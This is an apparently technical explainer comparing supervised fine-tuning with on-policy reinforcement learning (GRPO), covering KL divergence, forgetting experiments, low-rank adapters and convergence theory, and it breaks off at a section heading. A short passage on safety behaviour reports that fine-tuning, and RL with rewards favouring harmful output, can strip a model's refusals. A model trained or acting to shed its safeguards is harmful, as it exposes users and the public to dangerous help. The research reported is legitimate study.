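# Why on-policy reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning, and what that limits reward to teaching

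## What do supervised fine-tuning and on-policy reinforcement learning each do to a model?

Fine-tuning further trains a language model that has already learned from a very large body of text. Developers use it to turn a general text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, or to improve a model at a narrower task such as solving mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability that the model will produce a given set of example outputs. On-policy reinforcement learning (RL) scores outputs that the model itself has just written, then makes the high-scoring ones more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. Both methods adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it computes, and both can bring a model to a similar score on the task it is being trained for. They differ in how much of the model's earlier behaviour they preserve,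 and since 2025 several research groups have tried to explain why.

### A language model as a policy

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Sampling a token, appending it and repeating the process yields a whole output. The probability of an output y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

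log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

In RL, a model's probability distribution over outputs is called its policy, written π. The base model is the model before the fine-tuning in question, and its policy is π₀. In many of the experiments, the base model has already been instruction-tuned.

The probabilities of all possible outputs to a prompt add up to one, so training cannot make one output more likely without making others less likely. A training method is a rule for which outputs' probabilities to raise or lower, and how strongly.

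### The two objectives

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) presents the two losses side by side. A loss is a number that training reduces, and E[…] is an average over many prompts and outputs.

L_SFT = −E[ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from a fixed set of target outputs

L_RL = −E[ A(x, y) · log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π itself

Reducing the SFT loss pushes up the probability of each target token, given the target tokens before it. The push is strong where the model gave the token a low probability and slight where it gave it a high one. Other tokens become less likely only because the probabilities must sum to one. The targets may come from human writers or a stronger model, which makes them off-policy data. Outputs from an old copy of the model are off-policy too. If a developer samples outputs from π₀ once and reuses them for a whole training run, they are on-policy at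 the first step and slightly less so at each later step.

The RL loss uses outputs sampled from the current model, which is what "on-policy" means. An episode is one sampled output, from prompt to final reward. The advantage, A(x, y), is how much better the episode scored than a baseline, usually the average score of other attempts at the same prompt. A positive advantage makes the tokens of that output more likely, a negative one makes them less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect.

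It is not obvious why multiplying a log-probability by a score should raise the average score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the derivation. For one prompt, the average reward is the sum of π(y | x) · R(y) over every possible output y, where R is the reward. Changing the weights changes π and leaves R alone, so the gradient of that sum (written ∇, the direction in which the weights must move to raise it fastest) depends on the gradient of π. By the chain rule, ∇π equals π · ∇log π. Substituting this turns the sum back into an average over sampled outputs:

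∇(average reward) = E[ R(y) · ∇log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π

There are too many possible outputs to list, so policy gradient methods estimate the average gradient from a few dozen sampled outputs. They never differentiate the reward, so any program that returns a number can serve as the scorer. REINFORCE, the classic policy gradient method, replaces the reward R with R − b, where b is a baseline and the difference R − b is called the advantage. Subtracting b doesn't change the average gradient, because the b · ∇log π terms cancel when averaged over all outputs, but it makes an estimate from a few samples much less noisy.

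*DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes both methods as multiplying the gradient of an output's log-probability by a coefficient. For SFT the coefficient is always 1, and for a policy gradient it is the advantage. SFT is therefore a policy gradient on outputs the model didn't generate, with every output given an advantage of 1.

### One step of GRPO

Most of the experiments on language models use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, estimates the baseline with a second neural network, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO drops that network and computes the baseline from the rewards of a group of attempts at the same question. One GRPO step works as follows.

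1. Sample a group of outputs to one question from the current model. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question.
2. Score each output, for instance 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not.
3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. Assign the result, as the advantage, to every token of that output, and update the weights.

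Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The mean reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, would give about +1.73 and −0.58.) Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the update reinforces any pointless detour in a right answer and discourages the sound steps before the mistake in a wrong one. It takes many samples to separate the tokens that affected the result from those that didn't.

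If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. According to *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later variant, DAPO, discards questions on which no attempt succeeds, and another, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by the standard deviation because that division biases the update.

A developer may take several gradient steps on one batch of samples, but after the first step the samples come from a slightly outdated policy. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio of new to old probability, and clips that ratio to limit how far one batch can move the policy. *DeepSeekMath* avoided the problem by taking one step per batch. Its RL stage used about 144,000 questions and raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

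### Where the two methods differ

On-policy RL gets its name from training a model on outputs the model samples itself, whereas SFT can train it on text it would almost never have written. A policy gradient can only reinforce outputs that the model samples during training, so in practice it can't reinforce one with a probability of one in a billion.

SFT only gives the model outputs to imitate, whereas a policy gradient with a baseline also lowers the probability of wrong answers. This difference is smaller than it looks, because penalising failures mainly makes the gradient estimate less noisy. When the outputs come from the current model, the baseline cancels on average, so rewarding successes alone moves the model in the same average direction as also penalising failures.

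Supervised fine-tuning also gives denser feedback than RL. It corrects the model at every token of a thousand-token target, whereas an RL episode of the same length gives only one score at the end. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares RL to playing chess without a coach and finding out only who won. It compares learning from a teacher's outputs to watching a grandmaster, whose moves are excellent but come in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

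SFT and GRPO differ in all these respects, so comparing them directly cannot show which difference matters. Intermediate methods can help because they change fewer things at a time. *RL's Razor* includes "1–0 Reinforce", which trains on the model's own correct answers and ignores the wrong ones, and SimPO, which trains on pairs of good and bad outputs from outside sources. On-policy distillation has a teacher model grade each token that the student writes.

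| Method | Source of the outputs | Do failures push probability down? | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | outside source | no | every token |
| SimPO | outside source | yes | one comparison per pair of outputs |
| 1–0 Reinforce | current model | no | one score per output |
| GRPO | current model | yes | one score per output |
| On-policy distillation | current model | yes | every token |

Some RL recipes also include a penalty for moving away from the base model. Defining this penalty requires a measure of the distance between two policies.

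### Bits, entropy and KL divergence

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Entropy extends this to unequal odds. It is the average information gained from learning which outcome occurred, and for outcomes with probabilities p it is H = −Σ p log₂ p. The entropy of a pass-or-fail reward depends on the pass rate, which is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. It is 1 bit at a pass rate of 50%, 0.47 bits at 10%, 0.08 bits at 1%, and zero at 0% or 100%, because the result is then certain. Using natural logarithms gives entropy in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

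The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(P‖Q) = E[ log P(y) − log Q(y) ], with y drawn from P

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and the order of its arguments matters. Suppose a base model π₀ answers a question in one of two phrasings, each half the time, and the fine-tuned model π uses one of them 99% of the time. Then KL(π‖π₀), which averages over what the new model does, is 0.92 bits, while KL(π₀‖π), which averages over what the base model did, is 2.33 bits. If the other phrasing vanished, KL(π‖π₀) would rise only to 1 bit, but KL(π₀‖π) would be infinite. KL(π₀‖π) is therefore sensitive to old behaviour that the model has dropped, while KL(π‖π₀) is sensitive to new behaviour that the base model hardly ever showed.

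The names "forward" and "reverse" for the two directions of KL divergence are unreliable because papers use them differently. Shenfeld and colleagues call KL(π₀‖π) the forward divergence. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) calls a penalty with the same argument order "reverse-KL". In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) apply both words to the distance from an ideal policy for the new task, so the base model is neither argument. Writing out both arguments each time is clumsier but avoids this ambiguity.

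The SFT loss equals the KL divergence KL(data‖π) plus the entropy of the data, which training cannot change. Minimising the loss therefore means moving the policy π towards the distribution that produced the targets, however far that is from the base model, which is only the starting point for training.

RL with a penalty has a different destination. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) states the standard objective, which is to maximise

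E[ R(x, y) ] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the price of departure. (The anchor is often, though not always, the base model.) The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form: take π₀, multiply the probability of each output by exp(R/β), and rescale so that everything sums to one. With a reward of 0 or 1 and a base pass rate of 10%, the optimum has a pass rate of about 45% when β is 0.5, and above 99.9% when β is 0.1. In both cases the correct answers keep the same relative probabilities that they had in the base model. An output to which the base model gives no probability at all stays at zero whatever its reward.

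### Why the conservatism is implicit

Many RL recipes leave out that penalty, so it can't fully explain why a model stays near its starting point. *DeepSeekMath* included the penalty, with a coefficient of 0.04, but Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that by 2026 the teams behind the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3 used no penalty tying the policy to a reference model. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* lists several studies that got better results without one, and Shenfeld and colleagues ran their RL experiments with no explicit penalty.

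With β at zero, the objective doesn't depend on how far the policy moves from the base model. A policy that answers every question correctly in the base model's style earns the same reward as one that answers every question correctly in Latin. If training tends to end at the nearby policy, the cause must be the training procedure (where the samples come from, how large the steps are, when training stops). This tendency is implicit conservatism. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* described a similar idea earlier in robotics-style RL on fixed datasets, crediting on-policy algorithms with an "inherent conservatism" that keeps a new policy close to the one that collected the data.

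### Forgetting

Distance from the base model matters mostly because the model may forget, meaning that it gets worse at tasks other than the one it is being trained on. Chen and colleagues measure forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on a set of unrelated tasks after fine-tuning. After training a model on arithmetic puzzles, for example, they test its general knowledge, instruction following and resistance to harmful requests.

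The measure covers only what the chosen tests cover. A drop in score also doesn't prove that the model has lost knowledge, because a model that still has the knowledge but no longer answers in the expected format will score badly too.

### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning is free to change every weight. Most of those weights sit in large matrices, each of which turns a list of d_in numbers into a list of d_out numbers and so holds d_in × d_out weights. *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation, introduced a cheaper option. It freezes each matrix W and adds a trainable correction:

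W′ = W + γBA

Here A is an r × d_in matrix, B is a d_out × r matrix, r is the rank, and γ is a fixed scaling factor. The adapter for one matrix has r(d_in + d_out) trainable parameters, which for small r is far fewer than the d_in × d_out weights in the full matrix. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while its rank-1 adapter has 8,192 parameters. Rank-1 adapters for all the matrices of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, have about 3 million parameters in total, according to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). Training usually starts with B set to zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model.

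An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions its correction to a matrix can have, but not how large the correction is. Even a rank-1 adapter could ruin a model if its entries were large enough.

### Three claims and a question

Three results about on-policy RL appear to fit together. First, Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that it causes less forgetting than SFT at similar performance on the new task. Second, very small adapters appear to be enough for it. *LoRA Without Regret* matched full fine-tuning with a rank-1 adapter, and Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, got most of the gain on a set of school mathematics problems with a 13-parameter adapter. Third, *LoRA Without Regret* argues that each episode carries at most about one bit of information about the reward.

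The first finding concerns a distance between distributions, the second the number of adjustable parameters, and the third a rate of information. None follows from the others, because changing a few parameters can change a policy a lot, and one bit per episode adds up over millions of episodes. If all three hold, reward looks like a narrow channel into a model that already contains most of what it will use. The question is then whether reward can add new knowledge, skills, dispositions or goals, or only select among those that earlier training put there.

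## Does reinforcement learning leave more of the original model intact?

A fair test of forgetting has to compare RL and SFT at the same level of success on the new task, because a model that learned nothing from fine-tuning will usually have forgotten nothing either. Experiments differ in how closely they match the two methods this way, but nearly all find that models forget less with RL than with SFT. The results are less consistent on whether models trained with RL forget only a little, and on whether distance from the base model explains the difference between the methods.

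### The trade-off between new and old tasks

Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method and plotted each model's gains on the new task against its losses elsewhere. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use (writing correct calls to software interfaces). In a fourth experiment, they taught OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in a simulator.

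Both methods used the same prompts. The RL runs received a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. For mathematics and chemistry, the SFT targets came from two stronger models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, filtered to keep only answers with the right final result. To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and the robot model on opening and closing drawers.

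The learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data all affect how much a model learns and forgets, so the researchers varied these settings instead of comparing one run of each method. They then looked at each method's Pareto frontier, which consists of the models that no other model trained by the same method beats on both the new task and the old ones. Along the RL frontier, accuracy on the new task rose while the old scores hardly moved, but along the SFT frontier each gain came with a loss on the old tasks. The loss was steepest in mathematics, where the old scores dropped sharply for even a small gain. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some of the old abilities until it approached its highest accuracy on the new task.

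A frontier reflects only the settings tested. The lowest learning rate in the SFT sweep for language models was 0.00001, and a lower rate might have caused less forgetting.

To check whether the lower scores reflected only a change of answer format, Shenfeld and colleagues fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to the base model and to RL and SFT models with similar accuracy on the new task. They compared which paragraphs produced similar internal activations in each model. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the base model, the RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. SFT had changed how the model processed text unrelated to the training task, so a change of answer format can't fully explain the lower scores.

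### Gains and losses in models of up to 8 billion parameters

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three tasks: IFEval, which tests obedience to checkable instructions such as a word limit; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects; and Countdown, which asks the model to combine given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. The SFT runs imitated correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model. These are the results for the two largest models, in percentage points:

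| Model | Trained on | SFT: gain on that task | SFT: average loss on others | GRPO: gain on that task | GRPO: average loss on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
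| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

A negative loss means that the model improved slightly on the other tasks. SFT gained about seven points more than GRPO on IFEval with both models, so learning more could explain part of its larger loss there. It can't explain the Countdown results, where GRPO gained far more than SFT and lost nothing on the other tasks. These GRPO runs included a penalty for diverging from the base model, but removing it made little difference except for Llama models trained on IFEval.

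The average loss covers five tests: the two tasks the model wasn't trained on, the MATH problems, and two safety benchmarks, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. Chen and colleagues included the safety benchmarks because fine-tuning often erodes a model's refusal of harmful requests, so these tests are sensitive to forgetting. The safety benchmarks also strongly affect the average. A model that lost 90 points on each of them and nothing elsewhere would have an average loss of 36 points, about as much as the Llama model lost after SFT on Countdown.

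SFT seems to have damaged ordinary conversation as well as safety. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's reply to one from GPT-4, Llama 3.1 8B started with a win rate of 41.6%. After training on IFEval, MMLU and Countdown respectively, the rate was 23.5%, 11.6% and 0.0% with SFT, and 43.1%, 41.2% and 42.0% with GRPO. A win rate of zero is hard to explain by lost knowledge alone. The model may have started to treat every request as an arithmetic puzzle like those in Countdown, even if it kept most of its knowledge.

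SFT can cause forgetting even when a model trains on its own answers. Chen and colleagues tested whether the forgetting comes from imitating another model's style by using Self-SFT, which trains a model on correct answers it sampled from itself once, before training began. Llama 3.2 1B still lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 0.3 after GRPO.

### Does distance from the base model predict forgetting?

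Shenfeld and colleagues proposed a law to explain the gap. Under this law, the average KL(π₀‖π) on prompts from the new task predicts how much the model has forgotten, whichever method trained it. KL(π₀‖π) measures how far the fine-tuned policy π diverges from the base policy π₀. Such a law would be useful because nobody can test a large model on everything it used to be able to do. It is also surprising, since the measurement uses no prompts from old tasks.

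Their main evidence comes from a very small test bed. MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits. In their version, ParityMNIST, a network sees a digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so labelling a 4 as an 8 counts as correct. Each image therefore has several correct labels, much as there are many good ways to word an answer. They first trained a three-layer network on 500 of these images and 500 images of clothing from FashionMNIST. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

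The RL runs rewarded any label with the right parity, while the SFT runs trained on an arbitrary choice of correct labels. One SFT version labeled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, and another spread the even digits over 0 and 4 and the odd digits over 1 and 5. Across about 500 models per method, including checkpoints saved during training, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL(π₀‖π). A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96).

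Because the task was simple, the researchers could calculate, for each image, which distribution over correct labels was closest to the base model's own. They then used SFT to train a network on those labels, and it forgot even less than the RL networks. At least in this setting, then, the forgetting caused by SFT depends on how far its targets are from the base model's distribution, and is not inherent to supervised training.

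They also tried other predictors on ParityMNIST:

| Predictor of forgetting | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(π₀‖π) | 0.96 |
| KL(π‖π₀) | 0.93 |
| Total variation between the two policies' outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in activations (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. Changes in outputs predicted forgetting much better than most changes inside the network did. The table is weaker evidence about which direction of KL divergence matters, because 0.93 is very close to 0.96.

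In the language models, the fit with KL(π₀‖π) had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating both the divergence and the accuracy. Chen and colleagues measured the same divergence in their two smallest models and found a more awkward pattern. In this table the first number is the average loss on other tasks, in points, and the second is KL(π₀‖π):

| Model | Trained on | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
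|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

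GRPO has both the smallest divergence and the smallest loss in every row, as the law predicts. But between the two forms of SFT, the one with the larger divergence has the smaller loss in four of the six comparisons. The overall correlation is 0.52, or an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. That is not strictly comparable with the 0.71, which comes from a quadratic curve.

The divergences are even harder to compare between tasks. The Qwen model diverged by 34.9 and lost 0.9 points under GRPO on Countdown, but it diverged by only 3.0 and lost 14 points under Self-SFT on MMLU. If the divergences are totals over whole outputs, as their size suggests, long answers would inflate them. The law could still hold with a different curve for each task, but a developer would then have to measure a task's curve before using divergence to predict forgetting.

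Other tests have also given mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compares several ways of teaching new facts to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Divergence correlated moderately with forgetting on one dataset, but on another the correlation was often negative. Each correlation rests on only six points, so neither result is strong. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) returns to science questions, using Qwen 2.5 3B. The model again learned faster and forgot more with SFT, but divergence alone did not fully predict the forgetting.

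There is a theoretical reason to expect exceptions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the divergence should be measured on prompts from the old tasks, because that is where forgetting happens. They prove a bound for this case:

loss of average reward on the old task ≤ B · √(H · K / 2)

Here B is the range of possible rewards, H is the maximum number of tokens in an output, and K is the average KL(π₀‖π) per token on the old task. A model that hardly changes on the old prompts cannot lose much reward on them. A small divergence on the new prompts gives no such guarantee unless the two kinds of prompt are similar. The bound is also very loose. With outputs of up to 1,000 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, it guarantees a loss of at most 0.1 only if K is below 0.00002 nats.

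How much a model forgets also depends on its earlier training. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) trained some models for safety with GRPO and others with a variant that gives extra weight to the worst-scoring answers. They then fine-tuned the models in 48 ways. The models trained with the variant kept more of their safety reward, even where fine-tuning had moved them only a short distance. In a similar experiment, a model trained with GRPO and one trained with the variant each solved 73% of a set of mathematics problems before SFT on programming. Afterwards, the GRPO model solved 42.3% and the variant model 64.5%. A law based only on how far later training moves a model does not account for this difference between starting points.

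### Several new tasks in a row

Developers often train a model on one task after another, so forgetting can build up. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on seven tasks in sequence, including science questions, reading text in photographs, geometry and questions about medical images. For each task, they compared the model's final accuracy with the best it had reached at any point after training on that task. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 with GRPO. On the science questions, it fell from 95.2% to 76.1% with SFT and from 95.6% to 93.0% with GRPO.

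GRPO finished with a higher average accuracy than SFT, 60.0% against 54.0%, although it hadn't learned every task as well. On the medical images, accuracy rose from 21.8% in the base model to 62.2% with SFT and 41.3% with GRPO. On geometry, GRPO ended at 38.4%, barely above the base model's 37.7%, while SFT fell to 20.2%. Some of RL's stability therefore comes from the model having changed little.

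The same gap appeared in general abilities. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the base model scored 47.5% when it reasoned before answering and 40.0% when it answered directly. After SFT it scored about 30% both ways, so reasoning no longer helped. After GRPO it scored 48.3% and 42.2%. SFT on all seven tasks at once still cut the score with reasoning to 33.2%, so training on the tasks in sequence wasn't the main cause of the drop.

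Not every RL method did so well. A model trained with ReMax, a policy gradient method that takes its baseline from the model's most predictable answer, lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro with reasoning but gained 1.0 without it. The training apparently damaged the model's use of reasoning but not the knowledge needed for the questions.

Lai and colleagues repeated the comparison on shorter sequences. Over three tasks, a 3-billion-parameter model lost 4.4 points to forgetting with SFT and 0.4 with GRPO, and a newer 8-billion-parameter model lost 7.1 with SFT and 0.2 with GRPO. A text-only model trained on school mathematics and medical exam questions lost 8.7 or 10.4 points with SFT, depending on which subject came first, and less than 2 with GRPO. In the main experiment the learning rate for SFT was ten times that for RL, so the objection about learning rates applies here too. *Why Reinforcement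 Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* used jigsaw puzzles, a task the base model was unlikely to have seen before. The model again learned quickly with SFT but forgot a great deal, and it kept more of its prior knowledge with RL, though it learned slowly.

Luo and colleagues suspected that these tests were too easy. Most of the datasets in Lai and colleagues' sequence were two to seven years older than the model, so similar material may have been in its original training data. Luo's team built a new sequence from five datasets released between May and October 2025, covering medicine, navigation, mathematics, visual puzzles and financial charts. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-4B averaged about 35% on these tasks, compared with 49.5% for the base model used with the older sequence.

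RL caused much more forgetting on the new sequence than before. With GRPO, accuracy averaged 59.3% when measured right after training on each task, but 48.5% at the end of the sequence. SFT fell further, from 62.8% to 40.3%. GSPO, a relative of GRPO, had the highest average of the three right after training, 70.1%, and then fell to 55.9%. The GRPO model finished the sequence with an accuracy of 15.3% on navigation, below the base model's 20.8%.

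Both methods also weakened abilities the model had before the sequence. On eleven other benchmarks, the base model averaged 59.5%, the GRPO model 53.1% and the SFT model 44.9%, though GRPO did worse than SFT on one, a test of understanding everyday photographs. A modified RL method, which discouraged changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks, ended the sequence at 67.3% and raised the average on the other benchmarks to 64.3%. Ordinary RL therefore caused a good deal of forgetting that could have been avoided.

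These results are consistent with RL preserving abilities that are well established in the base model better than abilities that RL has only just taught. They don't prove it, because the two sequences differ in too many other ways, including the models, tasks and training details.

### Larger models

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran one of the larger direct comparisons of RL and SFT, using Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT. They trained both models on mathematics with GRPO for 200 steps, about 1.6 million sampled answers in all. Separately, they trained the same starting models with SFT on 40,000 worked solutions from Qwen3-32B.

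RL improved both models at mathematics, but on many other tasks the same RL training data made one model better and the other worse. SFT did more damage overall. It made Gemma worse on every test outside mathematics. Qwen also lost ability in many areas after SFT, but it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and it beat the RL models on one set of graduate-level science questions. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Qwen suffered less because its teacher came from the same model family and solved problems in a similar way. Their SFT runs used a learning rate 50 times that of the RL runs, so it is again hard to say how much of the difference is due to the training method.

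Using a larger model does not seem to be enough to prevent forgetting under SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their SFT runs on chemistry with Qwen models of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The larger models started out more capable, but the trade-off between performance on new and old tasks looked the same. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned safety-trained models of up to 32 billion parameters on school mathematics and found that larger models kept more of their safety behaviour at a given divergence. Both results concern SFT, so they can't show whether RL's advantage grows or shrinks with model size.

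The head-to-head comparisons only cover models up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the largest in use. Most of them also use tasks with a single checkable answer and runs that are short by commercial standards. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides some evidence from longer pipelines. It examines models that first learned to reason from DeepSeek R1's outputs and then went through further RL. The RL stage caused negligible loss on IFEval, but this is only one benchmark, and it measures only instruction following.

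### Safety behaviour

A model learns to refuse harmful requests through earlier fine-tuning, and later SFT can weaken this behavior even when the new examples are harmless. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that RL with automatically checkable rewards, such as those for mathematics and programming, leaves refusals in place. According to the paper, this must happen when the policy stays close to the base model in KL divergence and the reward is statistically independent of safety. The second condition is plausible for mathematics, because whether an answer to an algebra problem is correct has little to do with whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

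Other rewards don't meet that condition. When Sabbaghi and colleagues used RL to make safety-trained models more helpful, the models became less safe. A helpfulness reward rarely scores a refusal as the best reply, so training on it directly discourages refusals. The usual ranking of the two methods reverses when the reward deliberately favours harmful behaviour. *Bait* (2026) and several studies it cites find that such RL destroys safety behaviour more thoroughly than SFT on harmful examples does, while leaving the model's capabilities intact.

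## Why would learning from its own outputs keep a model close to its starting point?

Suppose a model trains only on its own correct answers. The training removes wrong answers but doesn't favour one right answer over another, so the right answers can keep the proportions they had in the base model. Among all policies that never make a mistake, the one with those proportions is the closest to the base model. This is the core of the usual explanation for implicit conservatism. The mathematics is sound for an idealised training method, which actual policy gradient methods only approximate.

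### The nearest policy that is always right

Suppose a base model answers a question incorrectly with probability 0.6, gives a correct answer A with probability 0.3, and gives another correct answer B with probability 0.1, so its pass rate is 0.4. If a developer samples many answers and throws away the wrong ones, A will make up 75% of what remains and B 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this procedure, called rejection sampling, yields the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the base model, KL(π‖π₀), among all policies that are always right.

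The proof is short. Write p for the pass rate and π₀⁺ for the distribution of the base model's correct answers alone (here, 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B). For every correct answer y, π₀(y) = p · π₀⁺(y). A policy q that is always right gives probability only to correct answers, so substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(q‖π₀) = KL(q‖π₀⁺) + log₂(1/p)

The last term is the same for every q. The term before it is zero when q equals π₀⁺ and positive otherwise. So π₀⁺ is the perfect policy nearest to the base model, at a distance of log₂(1/p) bits. Mathematicians call this nearest point the projection of the base model onto the set of perfect policies.

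In the example, the projection is log₂(1/0.4) = 1.32 bits away from the base model. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B is 1.53 bits away, one that always answers A is 1.74 bits away, and one that always answers B is 3.32 bits away. All four earn the same reward. If the SFT targets happen to contain only B, SFT moves the model toward the most distant of the four, because its loss doesn't account for how likely the base model was to give each answer.

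Even the nearest perfect policy can be far from the base model. The distance is 1 bit when the base model's pass rate is 50%, 6.6 bits when it is 1%, and about 20 bits when it is one in a million. If the base model almost never solves a task, no method can reach a high score on it while staying close by this measure.

Matching a teacher's wording can move a model much further from its starting point than learning to answer correctly does. Suppose a teacher's solution has 300 tokens and the base model gives each one a probability of one half. A model that reproduced this text with certainty would be 300 bits from the base model. Yet if the base model already solved the problem half the time, a policy that always solved it could be only 1 bit away. SFT on many examples rarely makes a model certain of one wording, so the actual distance is smaller, but most of the movement may still come from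 imitating the teacher's style.

### From one projection to a whole training run

Rejection sampling describes a single round, whereas RL repeatedly samples and updates. Shenfeld and colleagues connect the two by noting that, when rewards are 0 or 1, the average policy gradient equals the current pass rate times the SFT gradient on the model's own correct answers. Each RL update therefore points in the same direction as an SFT update towards the current projection.

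They then describe training as an alternation between two steps, where Π is the set of policies that the model can represent:

1. Find the perfect policy q_t that minimises KL(q‖π_t). By the proof above, this means keeping the current model's correct answers.
2. Find the policy π_{t+1} in Π that minimises KL(q_t‖π). This means fitting the model to those answers by SFT.

Their main theorem assumes a finite set of outputs, a reward of 0 or 1 and a convex Π. Under these assumptions and "suitable regularity conditions", policy gradient converges to the perfect policy in Π with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). In the three-answer example, one full round of the alternation reaches 0.75 and 0.25 if the model can represent any distribution.

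The theorem requires a convex set of policies, meaning that averaging the probabilities of any two members always gives another member. Neural networks of a fixed size don't generally have this property. Exponential families don't either, although Shenfeld and colleagues give them as an example in the theorem. Bell curves form an exponential family, but the average of two well-separated bell curves has two peaks, so it isn't a bell curve. The detailed version in the appendix requires an exponential family instead, and Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge there that neural networks don't generally satisfy this condition.

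The appendix also assumes that every policy in Π gives every output some probability and that Π contains a perfect policy. These assumptions can't both be true if wrong answers exist, because a perfect policy gives wrong answers no probability. Training can then only approach a perfect policy, without reaching it.

A more practical problem is that the theorem requires the model to fit its correct answers completely in the second step of each round, or with errors small enough that their sum over the whole run is finite. Policy gradient instead makes one small update towards those answers and then samples again. Even though each update is in the same direction as the full fit, the process can end at a different final model, as it does in the three-answer example.

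### Policy gradient favours the likelier answer

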